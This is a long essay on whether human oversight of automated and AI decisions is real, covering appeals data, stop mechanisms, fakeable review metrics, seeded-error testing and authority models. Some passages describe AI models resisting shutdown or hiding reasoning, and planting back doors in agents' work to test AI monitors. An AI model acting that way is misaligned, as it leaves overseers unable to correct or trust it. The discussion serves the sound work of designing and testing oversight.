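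The newest figures, for 2025, come from a separate reporting requirement. In KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. The apparent fall from 80.7% may not be real, because KFF included only the largest insurers this time and weighted them by enrolment. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so these figures don't show how many denials went unchallenged. Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente 40%. Either rate could reflect careless denials, missing paperwork or a generous appeals team, and telling which would require the underlying cases.

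### Stopping a system mid-task

Appeals come after a decision, but AI companies have lately paid more attention to the power to stop an AI agent while it is still working on a task. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced a public consultation, opened in September 2026, on a draft code of conduct for Microsoft's own models. Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) reports that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. A model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so for now the draft shows how Microsoft wants its models to behave, not whether they do.

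Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a different approach in a post on X on 10 October. He argued that companies should assume that any advanced model they use could be compromised, and should treat it like an employee with access to important systems who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) lists seven principles from the post. One is an "emergency brake", by which an authorised person could always "pause or shut down a model mid-task".

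The draft code concerns the model's own conduct, whereas Nadella wants the controls outside the model. His reason is that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code but cannot do the same with a model's behaviour. An external brake is the better safeguard in an emergency because it does not depend on the faulty model working correctly.

A brake supplies legal power and technical means, but someone still has to notice that it is needed. Nadella's principle that every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof, human-readable evidence would help, provided that someone reads the evidence in time. Suppose the lender's agent is sending the week's 1,000 refusal letters at 100 a minute, and a supervisor notices after four minutes that all of them are wrong. The supervisor can stop the remaining 600, but 400 applicants already have theirs.

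Stopping a system also doesn't undo what it has already done. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave them split between two incompatible databases, and a system that controls a ventilator cannot simply shut off. The AI Act therefore calls for a way to bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state. The lender could go further and hold every letter for a day before sending it, so that the same supervisor could recall all 1,000. This short delay would probably help applicants more than a faster way to stop the system.

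### Carrying on without the system

An organisation that cannot work without its AI system may be unable to stop it in practice. One of the seven principles is that no important outcome should depend on a single model. Landymore reports in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of Business* (2026) that Nadella said in a July interview that companies should arrange their software so that "any one model can go away" while they stay in control. Landymore points out that Microsoft stands to gain from this advice because it hosts the cloud infrastructure on which companies could run alternative models.

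A deployer can lose access to an AI system without deciding to turn it off. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, "hollowed out" firms* reports that Nadella called the ability to switch models a test of a company's control, days after the US government had forced Anthropic to cut off global access to two of its flagship models.

A second model protects the benefits office from a supplier that fails or raises its prices, but it does not bring back the office's caseworkers. If the two models make similar mistakes, switching between them may not correct those mistakes. For humans to keep control, the fallback has to include enough people who can decide cases themselves.

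It is hard for outsiders to tell whether an organisation has such people. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes this problem for firms that sell professional work produced with AI. A client cannot tell from a finished report whether the firm's staff could have rescued it if the AI had failed. The paper proposes that the firm promise a large payment if the work fails, which a firm without capable staff could not afford to offer. This would require courts to enforce payments larger than the client's actual loss, on the ground that the client has a legitimate interest in the firm keeping its human skills. The paper reports no known case of a court accepting this.

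The idea would not help people who have no contract with the firm and cannot choose another, such as benefit claimants. A direct test seems better for them. The benefits office could turn the system off for a day, without warning the staff, and count how many claims they decide correctly.

### Whether an unused power is control

Many people who could reverse an AI system's decisions never do. There is a simple argument that they have no control:

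1. A person controls a decision only if they make a difference to it.
2. A person who never uses a power to reverse decisions makes no difference to any of them.
3. Therefore, a person who never uses such a power does not control the decisions.

On the more plausible reading of the first premise, the person would change the decision if it were wrong. The premise could also mean that the person must actually change something, but that is too strict, because a lifeguard who rescues nobody on a calm day has still guarded the beach. On the first reading, a record without reversals counts against the reviewer only if there were mistakes to reverse. At the lender, 50 of the week's 1,000 refusals are wrong, so a reviewer who reverses none has failed. If the system were wrong once in 10,000 files, there would be about a 90% chance of no mistakes in the same 1,000, and we would learn almost nothing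 about the reviewer from the record.

The second premise leaves out the effect a power can have before anyone uses it. If the lender expects someone to check its refusals and reverse the bad ones, it has a reason to make fewer bad ones. This is the best argument for counting an unused power as control, and it holds only if three things are true.

The deployer must expect the holder to use the power if necessary, an expectation that will probably fade if nobody uses it for years. Reversal must also have consequences for the deployer beyond having to correct the decision. Restoring a driver's account costs Uber very little, while a fine of €825 million is a good reason to change its procedures. Finally, the deployer must be able to improve the decisions in response. The threat of reversal affects the people who build and run a loan-scoring system, but not the model itself. Developers could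 retrain the model on past reversals, but there are none if nobody has used the power.

American health insurance offers some evidence for this effect. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. That does not happen in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, or in the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance. KFF's figures for 2025 differ accordingly:

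| Type of insurance | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned by the insurer | Automatic independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | No |
| ACA Marketplace | 18% | 43% | No |

The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of independent review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to check their denials more closely at the first appeal. The figures fit this explanation, though the three groups also differ in their patients and the treatments those patients need. But the independent reviewer does use its power, and insurers know it will see every denial they uphold on appeal, which is very different from knowing that someone could in theory intervene. Any extra care this prompts also seems to come late, since the insurers had already issued all these denials before the appeals.

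The power to reverse a decision may decay if it goes unused, because it takes skill and a willingness to disagree, and both may weaken without practice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that people lose the ability to override a system precisely when the system is good, because it gives them so few occasions to step in.

There is some evidence for the loss of skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may account for some of the drop. The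 result is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and the two periods were only months apart.

The loss of willingness is harder to document but plausible. A reviewer who has approved 10,000 refusals in a row and wants to reverse the next one must explain to a manager why it is different, and may begin to doubt the earlier approvals. Hennis argues that a reviewer should disagree with the system often enough "to prove the route is real". That is reasonable when the system makes frequent mistakes, but if it makes very few, a reviewer who feels obliged to disagree now and then will start reversing correct decisions.

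Practice is a better remedy, since a person can practise using a power without waiting for a real mistake. Airline pilots use simulators to rehearse engine failures that most of them will never face in flight. The lender could have its reviewer decide some applications each week without seeing the system's recommendation, and could plant a few errors for the reviewer to catch. It could also practise switching the system off. A reviewer who has never reversed a real decision might still have control over the next one, but the lender has little reason to believe this without such exercises.

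Drills are worst at testing whether a reviewer is willing to stop the system. In a drill, the manager has asked for the system to be stopped, so the reviewer risks nothing by stopping it. A reviewer who stops it on the busiest day of the year, against the manager's wishes, could lose a promotion or a job.

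## Measuring human control and the ways each measure can be faked

The lender or a regulator could use six measures of human control, one of which is whether reviewers catch planted mistakes. A planted mistake in a file that looks like any other tests a reviewer's willingness to disagree better than a drill does, because the reviewer believes the override is real and may displease the manager.

| Measure | What a good result shows | What it costs the lender | Who could inspect it |
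|---|---|---|---|
| Step completed | A named person signed | Almost nothing | Anyone with the log |
| Review time | The file stayed open long enough to read | Little money, but it means monitoring staff | An inspector with the raw log |
| Override rate | The reviewer sometimes disagrees with the system | Almost nothing | Anyone, if the lender publishes it |
| Disagreement recorded before the AI's answer appears | The reviewer forms an independent view | About 12 minutes per file | An inspector with time-stamped records |
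| Prediction score | The reviewer knows how the system behaves | An hour or two per reviewer | An outside examiner |
| Seeded-error catch rate | The reviewer stops mistakes like the planted ones | Preparing the cases and keeping them secret | An outside tester who supplies the cases |

A completed review step is weak evidence of human control, as the sign-offs on unread cases at Cigna suggest. A very short review time can show that a review was inadequate, since nobody can read a loan file in two seconds. A long one is weaker evidence of a good review, because a reviewer can leave a file open for 12 minutes without reading it.

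Patterns in review time are more informative than averages. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether hard cases take no longer than easy ones. At the lender, an applicant with two employers and four debts should take more time to review than one with a single payslip. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking review times is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. The measure is also subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve the number.

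Recording the reviewer's own decision before the AI's answer appears gives more direct evidence of deference. Suppose a reviewer decides 100 applications unaided, disagrees with the system on eight, and changes seven of those decisions after seeing its answers. Either the system was right or the reviewer gave in, and someone can reread the eight files to find out. But the lender's queue contains only recommended refusals, so the reviewer knows the system's answer before opening a file. To hide the answer, the lender would have to mix in applications that the system recommends approving.

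A prediction test measures how well people know the system, but people can do well on it and still miss the system's mistakes, as the experiment with apartment prices showed.

### Three reviewers

A reviewer can fake the override rate, the share of the system's outputs that they reject, by rejecting outputs at random. It is still the most tempting measure because it is easy to collect and seems to show independence. In an invented example, three reviewers each handle the same 1,000 recommended refusals, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B rejects 5% of the files at random without reading them. Reviewer C reads the files, catches 60% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly rejects 2% of the correct ones.

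| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals stopped, out of 50 | 0 | 2.5 on average | 30 |
| Correct refusals overturned, out of 950 | 0 | 47.5 on average | 19 |
| Total overrides | 0 | 50 | 49 |
| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| False-override rate | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Share of overrides that are right | None to judge | 5% | 61% |

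B and C have almost the same override rate, although C stops 12 times as many wrong refusals. B's rate exactly matches the system's error rate, so an inspector who knew that 5% of the refusals were wrong might consider B the ideal reviewer. The inspector can identify A by its override rate of zero, but A can easily avoid this by doing what B does.

An inspector can tell B from C by rereading ten of each reviewer's overrides. About six of C's will be right, while the chance that two or more of B's are right is less than one in ten. At 12 minutes a file, checking ten takes two hours. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends a qualitative look at cases, which has to include the file itself because a language model could write B a plausible reason for each random rejection.

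Rereading overrides does not reveal the other 20 wrong refusals, which are among the 951 that C approved. An inspector would have to read an average of nearly 48 approved files to find one, which would take almost ten hours. It takes much less work to plant mistakes whose location the inspector already knows.

### Sensitivity and suspicion

A catch rate reported alone can also mislead, because a reviewer who overturns all 1,000 refusals catches every wrong one. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates the ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the readiness to raise an alarm.

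Suppose each file contains evidence, of varying strength, that the refusal is wrong. The evidence is stronger on average for wrong refusals, but the two groups overlap because some correct refusals look odd and some wrong ones look normal. The reviewer overturns a refusal when the evidence passes a threshold, called the *criterion*. A more suspicious reviewer has a lower criterion, which catches more wrong refusals but also overturns more correct ones.

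*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. If the evidence in both groups follows a bell curve of the same width, then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a standard bell curve. For C, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.02) is about −2.05, so d′ is about 2.3. For B, the two rates are equal and d′ is 0, which is the right score for guessing.

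A is harder to score because z(0) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, describes a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one case to each total. For the lender's week, the correction gives A a d′ of about 0.9 for doing nothing, because there are 19 times as many correct refusals as wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, A scores 0. A tester should therefore plant as many correct refusals as wrong ones and calculate d′ from those.

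Some of the planted correct refusals should look suspicious. The same paper points out that a test that counts only caught errors rewards suspicion, and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones. The lender could include an applicant who has two jobs but earns a total of £28,000, below the £30,000 minimum. A reviewer who has learned to overturn every refusal that involves two employers would overturn that one by mistake.

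The theory also gives a best criterion for a given reviewer, which depends on how common mistakes are and how much each kind matters. In the lender's terms, the formula in the paper is

threshold = (correct refusals ÷ wrong refusals) × (stakes in a correct refusal ÷ stakes in a wrong one)

The stakes in each kind of refusal, wrong or correct, are the difference between handling it well and handling it badly. If the stakes are equal, the threshold is 950 ÷ 50, or 19, so the reviewer should reject a refusal only if the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong refusal as from a correct one. C's two rates imply a threshold of about 8, which would be best if the stakes were about 2.4 times as high in a wrong refusal as in a correct one. Somebody has to decide whether that is the right balance between applicants and the lender, because it can't be determined from d′.

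In practice, d′ also depends somewhat on how suspicious people are. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes an experiment in which 31 airport screeners searched X-ray images under normal instructions and again when told to be readier to raise an alarm. Their d′ was lower in the second condition, probably because bags with forbidden items vary more in difficulty than harmless bags, so the two bell curves have different widths.

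If the lender's files behaved like the images in a second experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, and C became suspicious enough to overturn 10% of correct refusals, C's catch rate would rise to about 74% and d′ would fall to 1.9. C would seem to have become worse at the job, despite only having become more suspicious. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a second measure, d<sub>a</sub>, that allows for unequal widths. However, B would score about −1 on it, so it cannot replace d′ as a check for guessing. The simplest safeguard is to publish the catch rate and the false-override rate alongside any combined score.

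### What a test can establish

Suppose a tester plants 20 wrong refusals and C catches 12. The catch rate is 60%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If C caught 60 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%.

Twenty cases are enough to expose A and B. A catches none, and B has less than a 2% chance of catching four or more. But twenty cases are too few to enforce a precise standard. If the law required a catch rate of 50%, C would fail a 20-case test about one time in eight through bad luck, while a reviewer whose true catch rate is 40% would pass about one time in four. With 100 cases, each of these errors would happen about 2% or 3% of the time.

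The lender could plant ten wrong refusals and ten correct ones a week and reach 100 of each in ten weeks. This would add 2% to the queue, or 48 minutes to a reviewer's week at the current pace. Most of the work would be preparing the files. If each took half an hour, the 200 files would take 100 hours, though the lender could reuse them with several reviewers at different times.

These intervals account for chance but not for unrepresentative cases. The lender can plant only the kinds of mistake it knows about, such as missed second salaries. To help detect this problem, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing the share of the system's own mistakes that a checker misses by the share of independently planted mistakes that the checker misses. C misses 40% of planted mistakes. If an audit of real files found that C missed 60% of the system's own mistakes, the ratio would be 1.5, and the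 planted cases would be too easy. Such an audit is expensive, but the lender does not need to repeat it every week.

A mistake must also be possible to spot. Gaube and colleagues note that whether people detect errors depends partly on how easy the errors are to detect. If the nurse's second payslip is missing from the file, a reviewer who approves the refusal has not reviewed it badly, although the lender may have failed to collect the right documents.

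Finally, the test must not hurt anyone. If the tester changes the recommendation for a real applicant to a refusal and the reviewer misses it, a qualified person receives a refusal letter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software, where a test that lets its failures reach the live system "converts a test into an incident". The lender should use copied or invented applications, or hold back the letters.

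### Fake weapons at airports

Airports have the longest experience of planting errors in real work. Screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, so many X-ray machines insert a stored image of one into the picture of a passenger's bag, a method called *threat image projection*. If the screener raises the alarm, the machine shows that the item was fake. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they catch too few fakes.

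Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of the fake threats projected into X-ray images, and they cite earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. They then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. After correcting for the number of missed fakes in the sample, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of fakes projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those in bags. Screeners may therefore have caught some of the fakes by noticing that the image looked fake rather than by recognizing a weapon.

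Undercover tests have produced much worse results. In 2015 ABC News reported that American screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests in which government agents posed as passengers. Even allowing for the small number of tests, that suggests a catch rate of no more than about 12%. In another round two years later, the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%, according to a source quoted by Fortune (2017).

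The gap between roughly 88% and 4% does not measure how much the fake images overstate screeners' performance, because the airports were different and the undercover agents were trying to defeat the whole checkpoint, including its equipment and procedures. In one test, an agent set off a metal detector, and the screener who then patted the agent down missed a fake explosive taped to the agent's back. Even so, a high score on one part of the job is weak evidence that the whole checkpoint works.

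Test results also depend on who runs the test. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used to rely on local staff to run undercover tests at their own airports. When it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, screeners at most of them did worse than in the local tests, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress. One reason was probably that screeners recognised the local testers, since officials at seven of ten airports had trouble finding people the screeners didn't know.

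The problem persisted after the TSA set up a headquarters team to check the local results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 15,600 tests and found that the local teams reported higher detection rates at passenger checkpoints than the headquarters team did. The difference exceeded the TSA's own limit for reliable data, but the difference for checked baggage did not. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

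This could have happened even if local staff were honest. A lender that tests its own reviewers is in a similar position, and it has more to gain from a good result. A separate testing office within the TSA took stronger precautions. It told the airport's director only just before the tests began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because news of a test spreads quickly.

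Testing is also useless if nobody acts on the results. That office submitted nine security weaknesses to a new TSA process for fixing them, but by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them.

### Planted errors as training

Seeded errors may improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a problem for anyone reviewing an AI system that rarely makes mistakes. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the real displays contained a T. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, participants found more of the T's in the real displays and raised hardly any false alarms.

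The benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, participants looked for both T's and O's, and the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Eye tracking suggested that they looked more at shapes resembling the letters they had been shown most often but did not inspect more shapes overall.

The result suggests a danger for the lender, although loan files are much more complicated than letters on a screen. If the lender plants only files in which the system missed a second salary, its reviewers may get better at finding second salaries but no better at noticing a debt that the system has counted twice. Their catch rate on the test would then rise faster than their catch rate on real mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test cases secret and rotating them. The lender should also add new kinds of mistake as it discovers them.

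### Seeded tests of people who check AI

Researchers have often planted mistakes in AI output, as in the heart-sound experiment. The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues did this carefully. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. But that 30% error rate is much higher than the lender's 5%, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on overseeing AI is mostly theory or controlled studies of artificial tasks, with little evidence about what overseers do at work.

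AI companies have begun to plant errors in real work, though mainly to test other AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI use automated monitors to watch their AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the writers' own organisation, Apollo Research, has inserted faults into real records of agents' work to see which ones the companies' monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who check the work after the monitors. Anthropic has said that it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

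Pistillo and colleagues propose two tests. In one, the company would plant flaws throughout its AI agents' work, such as a hidden back door in code, and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. In the other, AI agents would submit deliberately flawed proposals for decisions reserved for humans, such as whether to release a model, and the company would count how many the responsible people override. American regulators already require something similar of medical laboratories, which must process real patients' samples together with test samples whose known results are withheld from them.

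The first test needs to cover all of the agents' work, not only what reaches a human. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, and people review about 50 of them. If the company picked those 50 at random, a flagged flaw would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a human, so even a perfect reviewer would stop almost none of them. Software filters the flags first, which should make serious flaws more likely to reach a person, but without a test nobody can say how much more likely. Similarly, at the lender, if C reads only 200 of the 1,000 files and signs the rest, a catch rate of 60% on the files C reads becomes 12% overall.

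Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error should get a break, a different task or retraining. That seems wiser than punishing reviewers, which would encourage them to warn each other about planted files.

### What it costs to fake each measure

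A measure is hard to fake if cheating costs nearly as much as doing the work. The lender needs five full-time reviewers to read every refusal properly but employs only one. The table compares ways to appear compliant without permanently hiring the other four.

| Measure | How to fake it | What the fake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Sign every refusal unread | 20 minutes a week, at Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds each |
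| Review time | Open 50 files at once and leave them for 12 minutes | Four hours a week, during which the reviewer can do other work |
| Override rate | Reject 50 refusals at random | A few minutes a week, plus 47 or 48 loans to people who do not qualify |
| Written reasons | Have a language model fill in a template | A few minutes a week |
| Decision recorded before the AI's | Look up the system's answer on another screen | A few seconds per file |
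| Prediction score | Coach reviewers on old test questions | A few hours per reviewer |
| Catch rate in an announced test | Bring in four extra reviewers for the week | 160 hours per test |

Random overrides are the only fake in the table that costs the lender money every week, because it has to make loans it does not want to make. The lender could lose less by overturning only one or two refusals a month, preferably of applicants just below the minimum income. That would be enough to pass a rule that treats a reviewer who never overrides the system as not reviewing.

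A reviewer who is coached on how the system treats second salaries will do better on the test and may also do better at work. If the examiner reuses questions, the reviewer only needs to memorise the answers, but if the questions are new each time, the easiest way to pass is to learn how the system behaves, which is what the test is meant to measure.

Faking the catch rate takes far more work than faking a signature, but a lender that knows when the test will take place can do it with only 160 hours of work. Employing the four extra reviewers for the whole year would take more than 8,000 hours, so the lender can pass an announced annual test with about 2% of the work that compliance requires. A reviewer can do something similar without the lender's help by reading carefully during test week and then going back to approving files unread. If the planted files could arrive at any time, neither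 the lender nor the reviewer could save effort this way.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

The best-known case of cheating on an outcome standard involved diesel cars. American law limited how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful pollutant, they could emit, and let manufacturers decide how to meet the limit. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

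Volkswagen wrote engine software that recognised emissions tests from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved while the wheels were turning. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped uncover the deception by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

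Volkswagen's software could detect when a car was being tested, so the company could evade a sensible standard even though the laboratory measured emissions accurately. A dishonest lender could similarly write software to detect files that look planted and send them to its best reviewer, with no time limit. Invented applicants may be easy to recognise because they have no credit history or because their files all arrive on the day the inspector visits.

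Regulators responded to the scandal partly by testing cars on the road. The equivalent for the lender is to test reviewers by mixing test files into their normal queue during ordinary weeks, so that nobody at the lender can tell which files are tests.

### Measures that survive a dishonest lender

No measure is reliable if the lender chooses the test cases, sets the test date and keeps the records. A 90% catch rate may then be no better evidence of human control than 1,000 signatures. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for replacing claims that a human is in the loop with explicit tests of the reviewer's power to review, but the value of such a test depends heavily on who runs it.

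Signatures still show whom to question. Review times can still expose a careless lender, but a dishonest one will leave files open to lengthen them. The override rate is informative if an outsider rereads a random sample of the overrides, since rejecting AI decisions at random does not make the rejections correct. A decision recorded before the AI's answer is good evidence if an inspector watches the session and controls what appears on the screen, but then the reviewer knows it is a test. Prediction scores remain valid despite coaching if the examiner writes new questions, but they still measure knowledge rather than control.

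The catch rate is the hardest measure to fake, provided that the inspector runs most of the test. The inspector should write the cases, include correct refusals that look suspicious, and have the files added to the queue at unpredictable times. If someone at the lender has to help insert them, only that person should know about them, and the inspector should be able to impose a serious penalty for a leak. The inspector also needs the original logs, because a lender that compiles its own results can leave out weeks with poor results.

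The inspector could instead apply for loans through the lender's public website, using invented applicants who qualify but have the kind of second salary that the system often misses. The inspector would need realistic credit records for these applicants and legal permission to use false identities. The inspector would also have to see what the system recommended for each application. Otherwise, a low number of refusals might mean that the system had improved, not that the reviewer had caught its mistakes.

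A regulator with thousands of deployers to watch could not do this for every reviewer, but it could send 20 planted refusals to a randomly chosen lender over a year, hidden among 52,000 real ones. If the lender's only reviewer stopped none of them, the regulator could be fairly sure that the reviewer's true catch rate was below about 16%, and could then demand a larger test at the lender's expense.

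## Whether the human holds real authority

Reviewers who catch planted mistakes have shown skill and a willingness to disagree. They may still have little real authority if they have no reason to keep checking files after the test, or if someone else has already narrowed their choices. Economists have studied this gap between the right to decide and actual control in companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, point out that shareholders have limited control over a company's board, which top executives may dominate, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

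### Why a principal approves without looking

Their model has a *principal*, who has the formal right to choose a project, and an *agent*, who investigates the possible projects and proposes one. At first all the projects look alike, and some would cause large losses, so neither wants to choose without knowing more. The principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α (at most 1) measures how far their interests coincide. In the simplest version, α is the probability that both have the same favourite.

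The agent finds out what the projects are worth with probability e. The principal finds out with probability E, and can raise E by spending more time and effort, at a cost of g(E). That leaves three possibilities:

- The principal knows what the projects are worth, chooses the best one and gains B.
- Only the agent knows. The agent proposes its own favourite, and the principal approves it because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice could be disastrous.
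- Neither knows, so nothing happens and the principal gains nothing.

The principal's expected gain is therefore

EB + (1 − E)αeB − g(E)

A small increase in E brings the principal B more often, but replaces the αeB that trusting the agent would have brought on average. The principal should keep adding effort until the cost of a little more, written g′(E), equals the difference:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

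Suppose g(E) = BE²/2, so each step towards certainty is harder than the last. Then g′(E) = BE, and the condition becomes E = 1 − αe. The table compares a mediocre adviser with an excellent one.

| | Mediocre adviser | Excellent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's chance of knowing (e) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Shared interests (α) | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Principal's chance of knowing (E) | 0.6 | About 0.06 |
| Decisions the principal approves on trust | 20% | 93% |
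| Approvals of a project the principal would not have chosen, as a share of all decisions | 4% | About 5% |
| Principal's average gain, before the cost of effort | 0.76B | 0.94B |

The excellent adviser makes the principal better off, but the principal now knows enough to choose in only 6% of decisions. In the 93% that the principal approves on trust, the adviser has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. The principal has good reason not to check more, because the extra effort would outweigh the benefit. More surprisingly, unwanted approvals do not become rarer, because although the excellent adviser seldom wants something different from the principal, the principal hardly ever checks.

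Handling two agents instead of one reduces checking further, halving E in this example if the burden of checking depends on the principal's total effort. Aghion and Tirole also find that principals investigate less when a decision is urgent. A larger stake increases checking, but the principal's stake would have to be about ten times as large, with the burden of checking unchanged, to bring E back to 0.6 with the excellent adviser.

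### The same model with an AI adviser

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of authority between people to an organisation that employs both a person and an AI system, as the lender does. In their model, the person chooses how hard to work at finding a good answer. The person works less hard as the AI becomes more capable, even when the person has the final decision, and also as the AI's recommendations suit the person better. If the AI has the final decision, the person tries even less, and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

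Putting numbers into one of the paper's formulas shows how much value the organisation can lose this way. Suppose a person working alone always finds an answer worth 90% of the best one to the organisation. The organisation adds an AI that finds the best answer 60% of the time, and the person is just as happy with the AI's answers as with their own. The person then works only hard enough to find an answer 40% of the time, and relies on the AI for the rest. The organisation ends up with 72% of the best possible value, down from the 90% it got from the person alone.

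Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may do better with a less reliable AI, or even one whose recommendations its staff dislike, because people then work harder to find their own answers. A hospital would struggle to defend that policy to its patients. Planted errors seem a safer way to get a similar effect, since they give the reviewer a reason to read carefully without making the real recommendations worse.

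The case for checking is also stronger with an AI adviser than with an employee. In the original model, a boss who checks less benefits because subordinates work harder when they expect to get their way. A loan-scoring system does not perform better when its reviewer stops reading, so the lender gets no such benefit. This might change with systems that act strategically. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests using the model to study whether such a system would have an incentive to share the information a person needs to use its off switch.

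The models are not evidence of how much real reviewers check. The models also rest on the assumption that people know how good their adviser is, which most of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment did not. A reviewer's effort depends on their beliefs about the system, which may come from the supplier's marketing.

### What control requires

Knowing the facts and having the right to decide may not be enough for control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two further conditions, developed for autonomous weapons but intended to apply more widely.

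The first is *tracking*, which requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would have behaved differently if the relevant facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It classified the photographs correctly until someone showed it a husky in the snow. The lender's system has a similar fault if it refuses the decorator because of three changes of address. The refusal is correct, since the decorator earns less than the minimum, but the system might have approved someone with the same income who hadn't moved.

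The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the lender's analyst knows the system misses second salaries but assumes the reviewer will deal with it. The reviewer accepts responsibility for every refusal but believes the system reads incomes correctly. Tracing fails because neither has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

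The person who satisfies tracing could be a designer rather than a reviewer, and the reasons that a system tracks could be a lawmaker's. Meaningful control does not guarantee good decisions. If a lender built a system to refuse everyone from a poor district, and its managers knew what the system did, people would be in control, but the policy would still be wrong.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask instead what the overseer needs:

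- *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access* is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would prevent it. It does not have to be perfect.
- *Self-control* is the ability to choose any available action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove it, as can work so dull that an ordinary person's mind will wander.
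- *Fitting intentions* are a wish to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to reject highly ranked applicants.

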